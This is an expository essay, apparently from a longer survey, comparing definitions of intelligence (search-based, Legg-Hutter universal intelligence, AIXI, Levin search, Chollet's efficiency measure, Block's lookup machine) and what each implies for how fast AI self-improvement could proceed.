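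The measure also quantifies what a heuristic contributes. Finding the one successful path among 10^10 takes about 33 bits of information. A heuristic that narrows the choice to 1,024 paths supplies about 23 of those bits, and the program has to get the other 10 by trying paths.

The number of bits depends on what counts as a random outcome. A good essay scores far more bits when compared with random strings of letters than with random strings of English words. Luck can also produce a high score, as when someone wins a lottery with odds of 1 in 16 million and gets a 24-bit outcome without any skill, so the measure has to apply to performance over many attempts. Deep Blue reached very unlikely outcomes in chess but could do nothing else, which is why Yudkowsky's definition includes "across domains".

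Evolution is a good test of the definition because it optimises without a mind. Suppose an organism would do best with particular letters at 100 places in its DNA. Each place can hold any of four letters, so singling out the right combination takes 200 bits, and random sampling would need about 10^60 tries. Natural selection needs far fewer if each correct letter helps a little by itself, because it keeps the correct letters while the others vary.

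It is still slow. In a standard approximation from population genetics, a gene that raises the number of offspring by a fraction s spreads through a population of N individuals in about 2 ln(N) / s generations. For an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000 that is about 770 generations. If the 100 letters spread one after another, they take 77,000 generations, or about a million and a half years for an animal with a generation of 20 years. (In practice several can spread at once.)

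Measured in bits alone, evolution would count as highly intelligent. The word "efficient" in Yudkowsky's definition rules this out, since evolution takes huge numbers of lives and generations to gain each bit. Evolution also bears on the compactness reading, because a process describable in a sentence, copying with errors and keeping what reproduces, led to human brains. But that process had billions of years, and it didn't have to evaluate candidates itself because the environment tested every one.

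### General-purpose search

GPS's programmers supplied its heuristics, which raises the question of where a general problem-solver could get its own. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) offers an answer. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. He thinks many people wrongly picture search as "babble and prune", which means generating complete plans and throwing away the bad ones.

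People planning a trip to the shops deal with the hardest constraint first and leave details such as the exact route for later. If they see that their calendar is tight and that there are shops everywhere, they choose a time and then whichever shop is convenient. If a plan consists of a time, a shop and a route, with 100 options for each, there are a million complete plans, but someone who can settle the three choices separately considers only 300 options.

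A search that can switch goals is also useful for breaking up problems. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same procedure to look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento and from Sacramento to Seattle.

Wentworth's best example of a general way to produce heuristics is problem relaxation. The solver ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the answer as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, the solver can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which passages to try first. Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. A busy person does well to choose a time slot first when planning a holiday, a meeting or a trip to the cinema, so a heuristic learned for one purpose can serve many others.

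He expects training to produce this kind of search inside neural networks. He argues that training favours compact solutions, because a solution that needs fewer weights leaves the other weights free to vary and so occupies a larger share of all possible settings. For a network that handles many kinds of problem, one search procedure with some general heuristics would need far fewer weights than a separate stored response for each.

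Ivan Vendrov disputed the claim about compactness in the comments. He gave what he called the standard explanation, that training with a penalty on large weights finds networks whose weights are small overall, which is different from finding short programs. He argued that if most weights were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but he put the practical limit at about two. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that the freedom may be spread across combinations of weights, in which case engineers couldn't use it to shrink the model by deleting individual weights.

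Vendrov nevertheless accepted that general ways of generating heuristics are a strong reason to expect search inside networks. He thought the argument from subproblems was weaker for transformers because they don't loop back over their own layers, though chain of thought partly makes up for that.

Part of the disagreement is about whether "search" has to involve generating and testing candidates. Oliver Sourbut noted in the same discussion that Wentworth's definition seems to cover fitting a line to data by a fixed formula, which compares no candidates. A trained network that returned good plans by recognising familiar situations would also be a general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense, even if it generated and tested no candidates internally.

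### Knowledge in place of search

Newell and colleagues reported an early measurement of how far knowledge can replace search. Their program, the Logic Theorist, proved Theorem 2.12 of *Principia* in one step and about ten seconds when it had all the earlier theorems in memory. It needed three steps and fifteen minutes when it had only the axioms and Theorem 2.03, and it found no proof with the axioms alone.

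Kurzweil observed that chess masters rely mostly on learned patterns. According to Newell and Simon, grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches, while the chess programs of the 1970s sometimes examined a million. They estimated that a master has to recognise around 50,000 patterns, each linked to suitable moves. They judged from this evidence that brute-force chess was much less promising than it had once seemed.

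Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and its victory counts against that judgement, although built-in chess knowledge also contributed. Later chess programs went back to relying more on knowledge. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, started from the rules alone and trained a neural network by playing against itself. It then examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program, and beat Stockfish in a match of 1,000 games. AlphaZero did far more calculation on each position, so these figures don't show how much calculation each program did in total.

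Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training can substitute for search. He trained AlphaZero-style programs of many sizes on Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. With ten times as much computation in training, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much search during the game to play at the same level. The ratio is specific to Hex, but it shows that in at least one domain designers can reach the same ability by adding either training or search.

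*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a transformer with 270 million weights, trained to rate the moves available in a position. It plays the move it rates highest, with no lookahead program. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on Lichess. This supports Vendrov's side to some extent, since strong play doesn't require explicit search during the game. But the model was trained on scores that Stockfish had produced by searching each position.

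Researchers have brought search back by running it while a language model works on a problem. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose several next steps, judge which looked promising, and backtrack when a line failed. They tested it on a game of combining four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 solved 4 per cent of the puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought and 74 per cent with the tree. The model both generated the possible steps and served as the heuristic for choosing among them, which is very close to the arrangement Newell and Simon described.

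More recent models learn to do something similar within a single text. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a version of its R1 model improved from about 16 to over 70 per cent accuracy on a set of American competition problems as it was trained by rewarding correct answers. The model's written reasoning also grew much longer during training, and came to include checking earlier steps and trying other approaches. In this case, training improved the search rather than serving as an alternative to it.

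In *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now*, Liu and Wang (2026) explicitly connect these methods with Newell and Simon's problem spaces. They argue that designers should improve how a model unfolds its reasoning over time rather than rely on adding weights. A system could begin with strategies that need little computation, such as hill climbing, which always takes the step that looks best, and switch to more demanding ones when it gets stuck. They concede that current methods search neither completely nor efficiently. Their paper is a proposal based largely on human psychology, so it is more a reason to build such systems than evidence that they will work.

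### Searching for a better searcher

If intelligence is guided search, finding a more intelligent system is also a search. The Computers and Automation paper described programming in these terms, with the contents of a computer's memory as the objects and instructions as the operators. For self-improvement, the starting state is the current program, the operators are changes to its code or training, and the test is whether the new version solves more problems with the same resources. Levin search does this without heuristics by running all possible programs and giving more time to shorter ones. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, an early program, tried to discover new heuristics using old ones.

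Better guidance can speed up a search much more than faster hardware can. In the ten-step search with two options at each step, doubling the computer's speed halves the time needed to check all 1,024 paths. A heuristic that lowers the average number of options from 2 to 1.5 leaves about 58 paths, almost eighteen times fewer. Rapid self-improvement is therefore more plausible on this view than on the view that intelligence comes mainly from computing power, provided that the new heuristics also help to find further heuristics. Fifty thousand chess patterns would not help with that, but general ways of producing heuristics might. Wentworth lists a rapid gain in general ability as one possibility if a system learns general-purpose search after it has already learned many heuristics.

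Two models quantify this idea, with very different results. In niplav's *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, each point on a grid represents a possible algorithm, and its height is how good that algorithm is at searching. The heights come from a method for drawing artificial mountain ranges. The program starts at a random point. At every step it moves uphill if it can, then examines all the points in a box around it and jumps to the highest. The box grows with the program's intelligence. The program's computing resources also grow by 0.1 per cent a step, so they increase slightly less than eightfold over a run of 2,048 steps.

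The feedback can produce sudden jumps. Suppose, in a simplified one-dimensional case, that a program on a peak of height 10 can search 10 points in each direction, and that a peak of height 30 is 12 points away. The program stays where it is until growing resources extend its range to 12 points, which takes about 180 steps. It then moves to the higher peak in a single step, which triples both its height and its search range.

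Nine of niplav's 14 runs had at least one such jump after the first step, and in one of them intelligence rose about sixteenfold. The jumps also stopped eventually. In one run the height went from 11 to 79, 173 and 246 in successive steps and then stayed there, while only resources kept growing.

This is weak evidence about real AI. niplav ran each setting once, called the rule for the size of the box largely arbitrary, and pointed out that real algorithms are not arranged like a mountain range, since most are useless and a few are very good. A commenter under the post, evidently niplav, no longer endorses it much. The model does show that steady growth in resources can lead to abrupt gains when a better searcher can see further.

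Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, treats intelligence as a limited multiplier on search. An agent chooses which hypothesis to test from a pool in which a fraction r would lead to progress. With probability β it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. The chance that a test succeeds is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r,

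so β measures intelligence on a scale from 0, for blind search, to 1, for an agent that always chooses best. The speed-up from greater intelligence is the ratio of the two agents' chances.

| Fraction of useful hypotheses (r) | Success per test, β = 0.1 | Success per test, β = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.901 | 8.3 |
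| Close to 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

The speed-up never exceeds the ratio of the two values of β, here 9, however hard the problem is. Luuk's simulations, in which agents explore artificial landscapes of 100 dimensions, gave speed-ups between 1.8 and 8.9 for this pair. The time per test had a larger absolute effect. An agent with β = 1 needed about 9 units of time when each test took 1 unit and 902 when each took 100, although the two landscapes also differed in other ways.

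The ceiling follows from how Luuk defines intelligence, and it is low only if the weaker agent is already fairly good. Against an agent with β = 0.0009, the limit is 1,000, and the simulations reached 82. The agents also choose from a pool that somebody else has filled, and they can't invent a test that takes fewer resources. A more intelligent researcher may be able to fill the pool and invent such a test. Luuk acknowledges that the model omits reusing earlier results and creating knowledge by reasoning alone.

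The two models differ mainly in two assumptions. In niplav's model, a discovery improves the searcher, and a larger box takes no longer to examine. In Luuk's model, β stays fixed throughout a run and every test takes time. A mixture of the two seems closer to actual self-improvement. Suppose useful changes are rare, β starts at 0.1, and each success doubles it. The first improvement then takes 10 tests on average, and the next three take 5, 2.5 and 1.25. After that, β reaches 1 and every further improvement takes one test, so progress speeds up about tenfold and then becomes steady.

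The first four improvements need about 19 tests. Run one at a time, the tests take 19 minutes if each lasts a minute, but almost five years if each requires training a large model for three months. Running them in parallel would help but require more computing power, and each round of improvement would still take three months. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital domains, where trials can be fast. AI research includes both kinds of work, since a program can time a change to its search code in seconds but may have to train a model for weeks to judge a new training method.

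## Intelligence as general problem-solving and efficient learning

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if the rules of chess had changed, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. Many researchers think "intelligence" ought to mean this flexibility. Some define intelligence as success at many kinds of problem, and others as the ability to learn new skills from little experience. Both definitions have exact formulas that use Kolmogorov complexity.

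### A score summed over all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who later worked at Google DeepMind, condensed experts' definitions of intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this exact, they describe an agent that sends actions to an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. The agent doesn't know the rules at the start, so it has to find out which actions bring reward.

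Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where this total can't exceed 1 and where a program could compute the probability of each response. The agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = the sum over all environments μ of 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ),

where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. Each extra bit in the shortest description of an environment halves its weight.

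Three of their toy environments, with slightly simplified rewards, show how the sum works. In each, k counts the agent's actions.

- **Alternation.** The agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns 2^−k whenever its choice differs from the previous one. Perfect alternation earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which comes to 1/2. Random choices earn half of that.
- **Two coins.** The agent guesses how many heads two fair coins will show, and a correct guess earns 2^−k. One head comes up half the time, so always guessing "one" earns 1/2 on average. Random guesses earn 1/3.
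- **The slide.** At the bottom of a playground slide, the agent can rest and earn 2^−(k+4), or climb and earn nothing. After a climb it slides down on the next turn and earns 2^−k. Always resting earns 1/16 in total, and always climbing earns 1/3.

Suppose the shortest programs for these environments are 3, 4 and 5 bits long. (Real ones would be longer.) The table compares an agent that acts at random, a short-sighted agent that always takes the largest immediate reward, and a planner that also considers later rewards. Suppose also that the last two already know the rules.

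| Environment | Weight | Random | Short-sighted | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two coins | 1/16 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slide | 1/32 | 0.225 | 0.0625 | 0.33 |
| Weighted total | | 0.059 | 0.096 | 0.104 |

The short-sighted agent does worse on the slide than the random agent, which sometimes climbs by accident. The short-sighted agent still has the higher total because the slide has the smallest weight. Deep Blue would score very low on the full measure. It gets a high reward in chess, but chess has a tiny weight because describing it takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation.

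An infinite number of environments can't all have the same weight, so some have to count for more. Legg and Hutter justify favouring the simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is preferable. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An IQ test would mark 58 wrong, so it implicitly tests whether people use Occam's razor.

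*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter acknowledge a separate technical problem, which is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so changing the computer can change which of two agents scores higher. If a translator between two computers is 100 bits long, the weight of an environment can differ between them by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter expect simple computers to rank highly intelligent agents similarly, but they have no proof.

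The measure does not depend on how an agent works. A huge table listing the right action for every situation would score as well as an agent that reasoned its way to the same actions, and Legg and Hutter accept this because both would be equally capable. They also leave out how much computation an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Newell and Simon, by contrast, defined intelligence as making good choices with limited resources.

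### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already designed an agent that gets the highest possible score on this measure. He called it AIXI. It combines decision theory with a method of prediction by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who weighted every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity. On each turn AIXI does the following:

1. It takes every computable environment that fits everything seen so far and weights it by 2^−K.
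2. It works out the expected total reward of every possible course of action, averaged over those environments.
3. It takes the first action of the best course, observes the result and starts again.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" Every "yes" wins the note and every "no" loses it, except that if the player says "yes" in round 13, the questioner shoots them. Suppose the rule "yes always wins" takes 20 bits to encode and the true rule takes 30. Both fit the first twelve rounds, so AIXI gives the first rule 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the second, and says yes in round 13. Legg and Hutter call this the intelligent choice even though it is fatal. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and live, but only by luck.

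No computer can run AIXI. Finding K for an environment requires checking whether any shorter program describes the same environment, which meets the halting problem again because no general method can determine whether each of those programs will finish. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, therefore constructed a computable version, AIXItl, which does better than any other agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most time t per turn. Each turn of AIXItl takes computing time of the order of t × 2^l. With programs of only 100 bits that take a microsecond each, one turn would last about 40 million billion years.

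Hutter also explains that he defined AIXI, an agent nobody can build, to state the problem that AI researchers are trying to solve. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, he writes, but it would not by itself produce a machine that can drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody has stated those problems exactly.

### Levin search

Levin search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973, is also general but needs a lot of computation. It works on any problem whose answers are quick to check, such as finding a factor of a number. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces it with an example of two programs. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone. Levin search does the same with all possible programs, giving a program l bits long a 2^−l share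 of the computer's time. It checks every output and discards the wrong ones.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes how one processor can do this in rounds. In a round with a budget of 8 steps, a one-bit program runs for 4 steps, a two-bit program for 2 and a three-bit program for 1. If none of them solves the problem, the budget doubles to 16 and the search starts again with programs of up to four bits. The programs are encoded so that no program is the beginning of another, which keeps their total steps within the budget.

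The search takes up to 2^l times as long as running the right program from the start, or 2^(l+1) times in the version with rounds. If a 50-bit program solves a problem in one second, Levin search may need 2^50 seconds, or about 36 million years. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* points out that this factor may be huge but doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and by that standard Levin search is as fast as the best program.

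Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to avoid the factor. His algorithm starts with a slow but correct program and spends 10 per cent of its time listing mathematical proofs, looking for any that show that another program gives the same answers within some time limit. It spends another 10 per cent calculating those limits, and the remaining 80 per cent running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. On large enough inputs, and if the time limits are quick to calculate, the algorithm takes about five times as long as the fastest program that has such a proof. But it has to find the proof first, and if the proof is 1,000 bits long, Hutter's bound on the time this takes is more than 10^302 steps. He adds that researchers have applied Levin search successfully to some problems "when handled with care".

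A short formula for general intelligence therefore exists on paper. For anyone who accepts Legg and Hutter's definition, AIXItl supports the compactness reading, since a short program could approach the ideal with enough computing power. AIXI itself fails even the computability reading. In practice, AIXItl relies on brute force and needs far more computing power than any foreseeable computer could provide. Having a simple formula for intelligence is thus very different from knowing how to build it, because the formula gives no guidance about which of the 2^l programs to try first.

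### The no-free-lunch theorem

A theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 seems to rule out general intelligence altogether. It concerns algorithms that search a finite set of candidates, each of which has a value from a finite list, and that never test the same candidate twice. Write f for a problem, meaning one particular assignment of values to candidates, and d for the sequence of values that an algorithm sees in its first m tests. Then for any two algorithms A and B, and any d,

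the sum over all f of P(d | f, m, A) = the sum over all f of P(d | f, m, B).

When every possible problem counts equally, no algorithm performs better across all of them than any other, including one that chooses at random.

For example, suppose each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. Any algorithm finds a prize in the first box it opens in four of them, within two boxes in six, and within three boxes in seven, since the eighth has no prize. These counts are the same whether the algorithm opens the boxes from left to right or chooses its second box based on what was in the first.

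François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the programming library Keras, used the theorem in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that if no problem-solving algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, and an algorithm can only be good or bad at a specific problem. He added that every intelligent system we know is specialised. Go programs are good at Go, octopuses at being octopuses and humans at being human, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. (The essay also argued from the pace of scientific progress, which is a separate point.)

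Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the no free lunch theorem trivial and said that using it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". They object that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, most of which have no pattern at all, unlike problems in the real world.

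Yudkowsky's example is predicting coin flips. Someone who starts out thinking that every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely will still expect a 50 per cent chance of tails after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession does better. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the chance of heads as 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, while a program that always predicts a 73 per cent chance of heads is right only for coins with that bias. But Laplace's rule can't learn the pattern in HTTHTTHTT. It settles on a one-third chance of heads, whereas a person soon predicts each flip almost with certainty. An ideal predictor that used Solomonoff's method would be more general than Laplace's rule, since it could learn any pattern that a short enough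 program can generate. In Yudkowsky's view, this ordering from narrow to general is real because the world contains patterns. People can work on the Moon, where no human ancestor ever lived, because the same laws hold there as on Earth.

A counting argument supports him. There are 2^1,000 sequences of 1,000 flips but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. Nearly all the sequences in the theorem's average therefore contain nothing to learn. Legg and Hutter gave an earlier critic the same reply in 2007, saying that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight all environments equally.

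Chollet (2019) later made a more careful argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He acknowledges that the problems that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible problems, and he takes the theorem to show that a learner has to make assumptions about its data. He still holds that human intelligence is specialised, and compares it with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for the savannah and can also climb Everest, but they can't survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

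Yudkowsky stresses how far human abilities extend beyond the conditions they evolved in, while Chollet stresses their limits, so they disagree partly about what "general" means. The theorem does not rule out a machine much more general than a person, which is the possibility that matters for self-improvement. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that people may eventually build systems that have a wider range than humans, or that generalise better within the human range.

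### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's own definition starts from an objection to tests of skill. Engineers can "buy" as much skill as they like by building the solution into a system or giving it unlimited training data. A program could store a good action for each of a huge number of situations in a video game, then respond to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough data this method would beat any game, but the program would be no better prepared for a different game. Chollet concludes that skill is only the product of intelligence. A chess program displays the intelligence of the people who wrote it, much as a written proof displays the mathematician's.

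He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters and how likely each course of training is, a task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the information about the task that the system has before training starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Chollet measures both in bits and expresses them as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that shortest program that one still couldn't derive from the system's starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples. It runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 if nothing new comes up after training.

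Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 of those bits and train on a lesson that contains the other 800. The first system absorbs everything in one lesson, so its experience is 800 bits. The second absorbs only 100 bits each time and has to repeat the lesson eight times. Chollet counts the information that was available at each step and that the system still lacked, so the second system's experience is 800 + 700 + 600 and so on down to 100, or 3,600 bits. The table below shows their scores if the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. The third row shows a program whose engineers wrote in the whole solution.

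| System | Skill | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.13 |
| Hand-written program | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast learner, the slow learner and the hand-written program would all score the same on a test of skill. Under Chollet's formula for intelligence, the fast learner scores almost four times as high as the slow one, and the hand-written program scores zero because it never has to deal with anything its engineers didn't prepare it for.

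Chollet also disagrees with Occam's razor about what makes a good learner. In one of his examples, a program has to label points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if the number is above zero", but it gets the next point wrong, because −0.1 turns out to be "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping information that looked useless in the past. But if −0.1 had been "false", the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. The example shows that the simplest rule can fail, but not how often it does.

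Chollet's measure, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. He devised the ARC puzzles as a practical substitute. Each puzzle gives about three examples of its rule and assumes only knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and basic geometry. He presents his definition of intelligence as useful, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, supports the definition but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills.

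The two definitions have more in common than the dispute over the theorem suggests. Legg and Hutter note that agents that learn quickly from data also score higher on their measure, because an agent loses reward while it is still learning. Chollet's main formula leaves out computing time, although he says one could add it. So a system that tried every possible program for a billion years between lessons could in principle do well on both.

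### What each definition implies for self-improvement

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, self-improvement has a ceiling because no agent can score higher than AIXI. The ceiling is far beyond the reach of any real system, so it is little help in predicting how fast a system could improve. The definition also makes it hard for an improvement operator to compare versions of a system. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that the score is only computable in the limit, so a calculation can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close it is. A practical test has to use a sample of environments, and a self-improving system might improve only on that sample.

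Hutter's 2002 algorithm gets faster as it runs by switching to a better program whenever it proves that one exists. But its routines for finding proofs and dividing up computing time never change, so a faster program for the task doesn't help it find the next one. In Yampolskiy's terms, this is ordinary self-improvement, not RSI. The gains also stop once it is running the fastest program it can prove correct.

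Chollet's definition separates skill from intelligence, which forecasts of self-improvement often combine. A system that gets better at its current tasks, or collects more data, has gained skill but not intelligence. To become more intelligent, it has to need less experience to learn the next new task. These gains in efficiency could compound. If the first version needs 1,000 experiments to learn how to build the second, and each version needs half as many as the one before, ten improvements take fewer than 2,000 experiments, compared with 10,000 if efficiency stayed the same.

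The halving can't continue forever, because even a perfect learner has to get the missing information from somewhere. In the worked example, the slow learner could become at most 3.8 times as efficient, which would make it match the fast one. To need fewer than 800 bits of experience, it would have to bring more knowledge from earlier tasks, which counts as priors in Chollet's formula. A company that only wants its system to learn quickly wouldn't care whether the improvement came from priors or efficiency.

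Chollet suggests that researchers could use a computable approximation of his formula as the target when designing intelligent systems, and a machine that designs its successor could presumably do the same. But his tests work only with tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before. A task is no longer new once it has helped to choose between two versions of a system, so an improvement operator that relied on these tests would need a constant supply of new tasks.

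### One core method or many separate skills

The speed of self-improvement may also depend on whether general ability comes from one method or many. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an exploratory essay, contrasts two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that a single kind of algorithm handles most real-world problems efficiently. The ensemble hypothesis is that any efficient general intelligence combines many narrow methods with something that creates them or chooses between them. "Compact" here means "not made of many parts", which differs from the compactness reading. AIXI has a short description, but the essay doesn't count it as compact.

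Suppose each round of research halves the error rate of an AI system's predictions, from 16 per cent to 8, then 4, then 2, so that each gain is smaller than the last. If one core method makes the predictions in a hundred fields, each round improves all hundred at once, and the improved system may also be better at research. If each field has its own method, somebody has to repeat the work a hundred times. The essay concludes that takeoff, meaning the rise from roughly human to far greater ability, would be considerably slower if each field has its own method, and that strongly superhuman AI might not be worth its cost. It acknowledges that the calculation behind these conclusions applies only to some uses of prediction, such as pricing insurance, and that returns could rise steeply where the best predictor takes the whole market.

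Its main evidence for ensembles comes from the brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to recognise faces while they still recognise objects, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. As evidence against ensembles, the essay mentions that people born blind use the visual part of the brain to read Braille. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet adds AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days with a simpler design than its predecessor and without any human games.

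Much of this evidence fits a mixture of the two hypotheses. A general learning method trained mostly on human faces would also become specialised in human faces, so the evidence from babies doesn't show that the brain has a separate way of learning for each skill. Sutton's distinction between what a mind knows and how it learns fits the same pattern. The ensemble hypothesis also allows for a part that generates narrow methods when needed, and improving that part would help in every field where it is used.

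Even a pure ensemble wouldn't rule out recursive self-improvement, because AI research is one of the fields a system could be good at. An AI that was excellent at designing AI systems and mediocre at everything else could still design a better designer. Its successors would have to learn medicine, law and engineering one at a time, with whatever data and experiments each requires.

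## How far brute force can go

With unlimited computing power, Levin search would solve any problem whose answers are quick to check. Computing power is limited, so the brute-force reading depends on how much blind trial can solve with the resources people have. Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine that succeeded through sheer quantity of storage or trial would be intelligent.

### A machine that looks up every reply

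Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written out every conversation of that length in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps in the way Block's Aunt Bertha would. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person's second sentence it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block's argument runs as follows:

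1. Suppose intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. People can type only a finite number of different texts in an hour, so a complete list of the sensible conversations is possible in principle.
3. A machine that looks up its replies in that list has the capacity.
4. The machine is not intelligent. Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.
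5. Intelligence is therefore more than the capacity to reply sensibly. It also depends on how the replies come about.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. He allows that a machine could be intelligent if it had its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems.

Block defends the fourth step with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant but is no evidence of his own ability. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this shows in how it uses language rather than in its inner workings. Block had considered one possible difference in behaviour, that a finished list can't cover this morning's news, and answered that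 a castaway who had heard no news for 25 years could still be intelligent.

The list would be impossibly long. There are 27^100, or about 10^143, ways to fill a message of 100 characters with letters and spaces, and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Block assumes that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, with about 10^15 meaningful choices for each, which gives about 10^1,500 possible conversations. If the two parties take turns, storing a single reply to each possible series of remarks would cut this to roughly 10^750 entries.

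Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition he attacks is supposed to capture what "intelligence" means. That is a fair answer to the definition, but it leaves open whether any physically possible machine could converse well without being intelligent. How the list came about also matters, because if a short program could regenerate all 10^750 entries, that program would be a much better candidate for intelligence than the list.

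### Should the definition include efficiency?

An obvious fix is to require that an intelligent system reply sensibly without using astronomical resources. Aaronson (2011) describes the argument for this requirement in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. A compact, efficient program that conversed like a person would need ways to represent concepts, learn and reason, because nothing else could explain how so small a program could converse this way. He finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, because two programs with identical behaviour would then differ in whether they were conscious or intelligent just because one was efficient.

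Aaronson himself concludes only that the theory of computability can't show that machines will never pass a conversational test. He assumes that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one decides that the other is conscious, and a finite table could cover every conversation up to that length. Anyone who thinks machines will never pass has to claim that they would need astronomical resources. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for that claim and no prospect of a proof.

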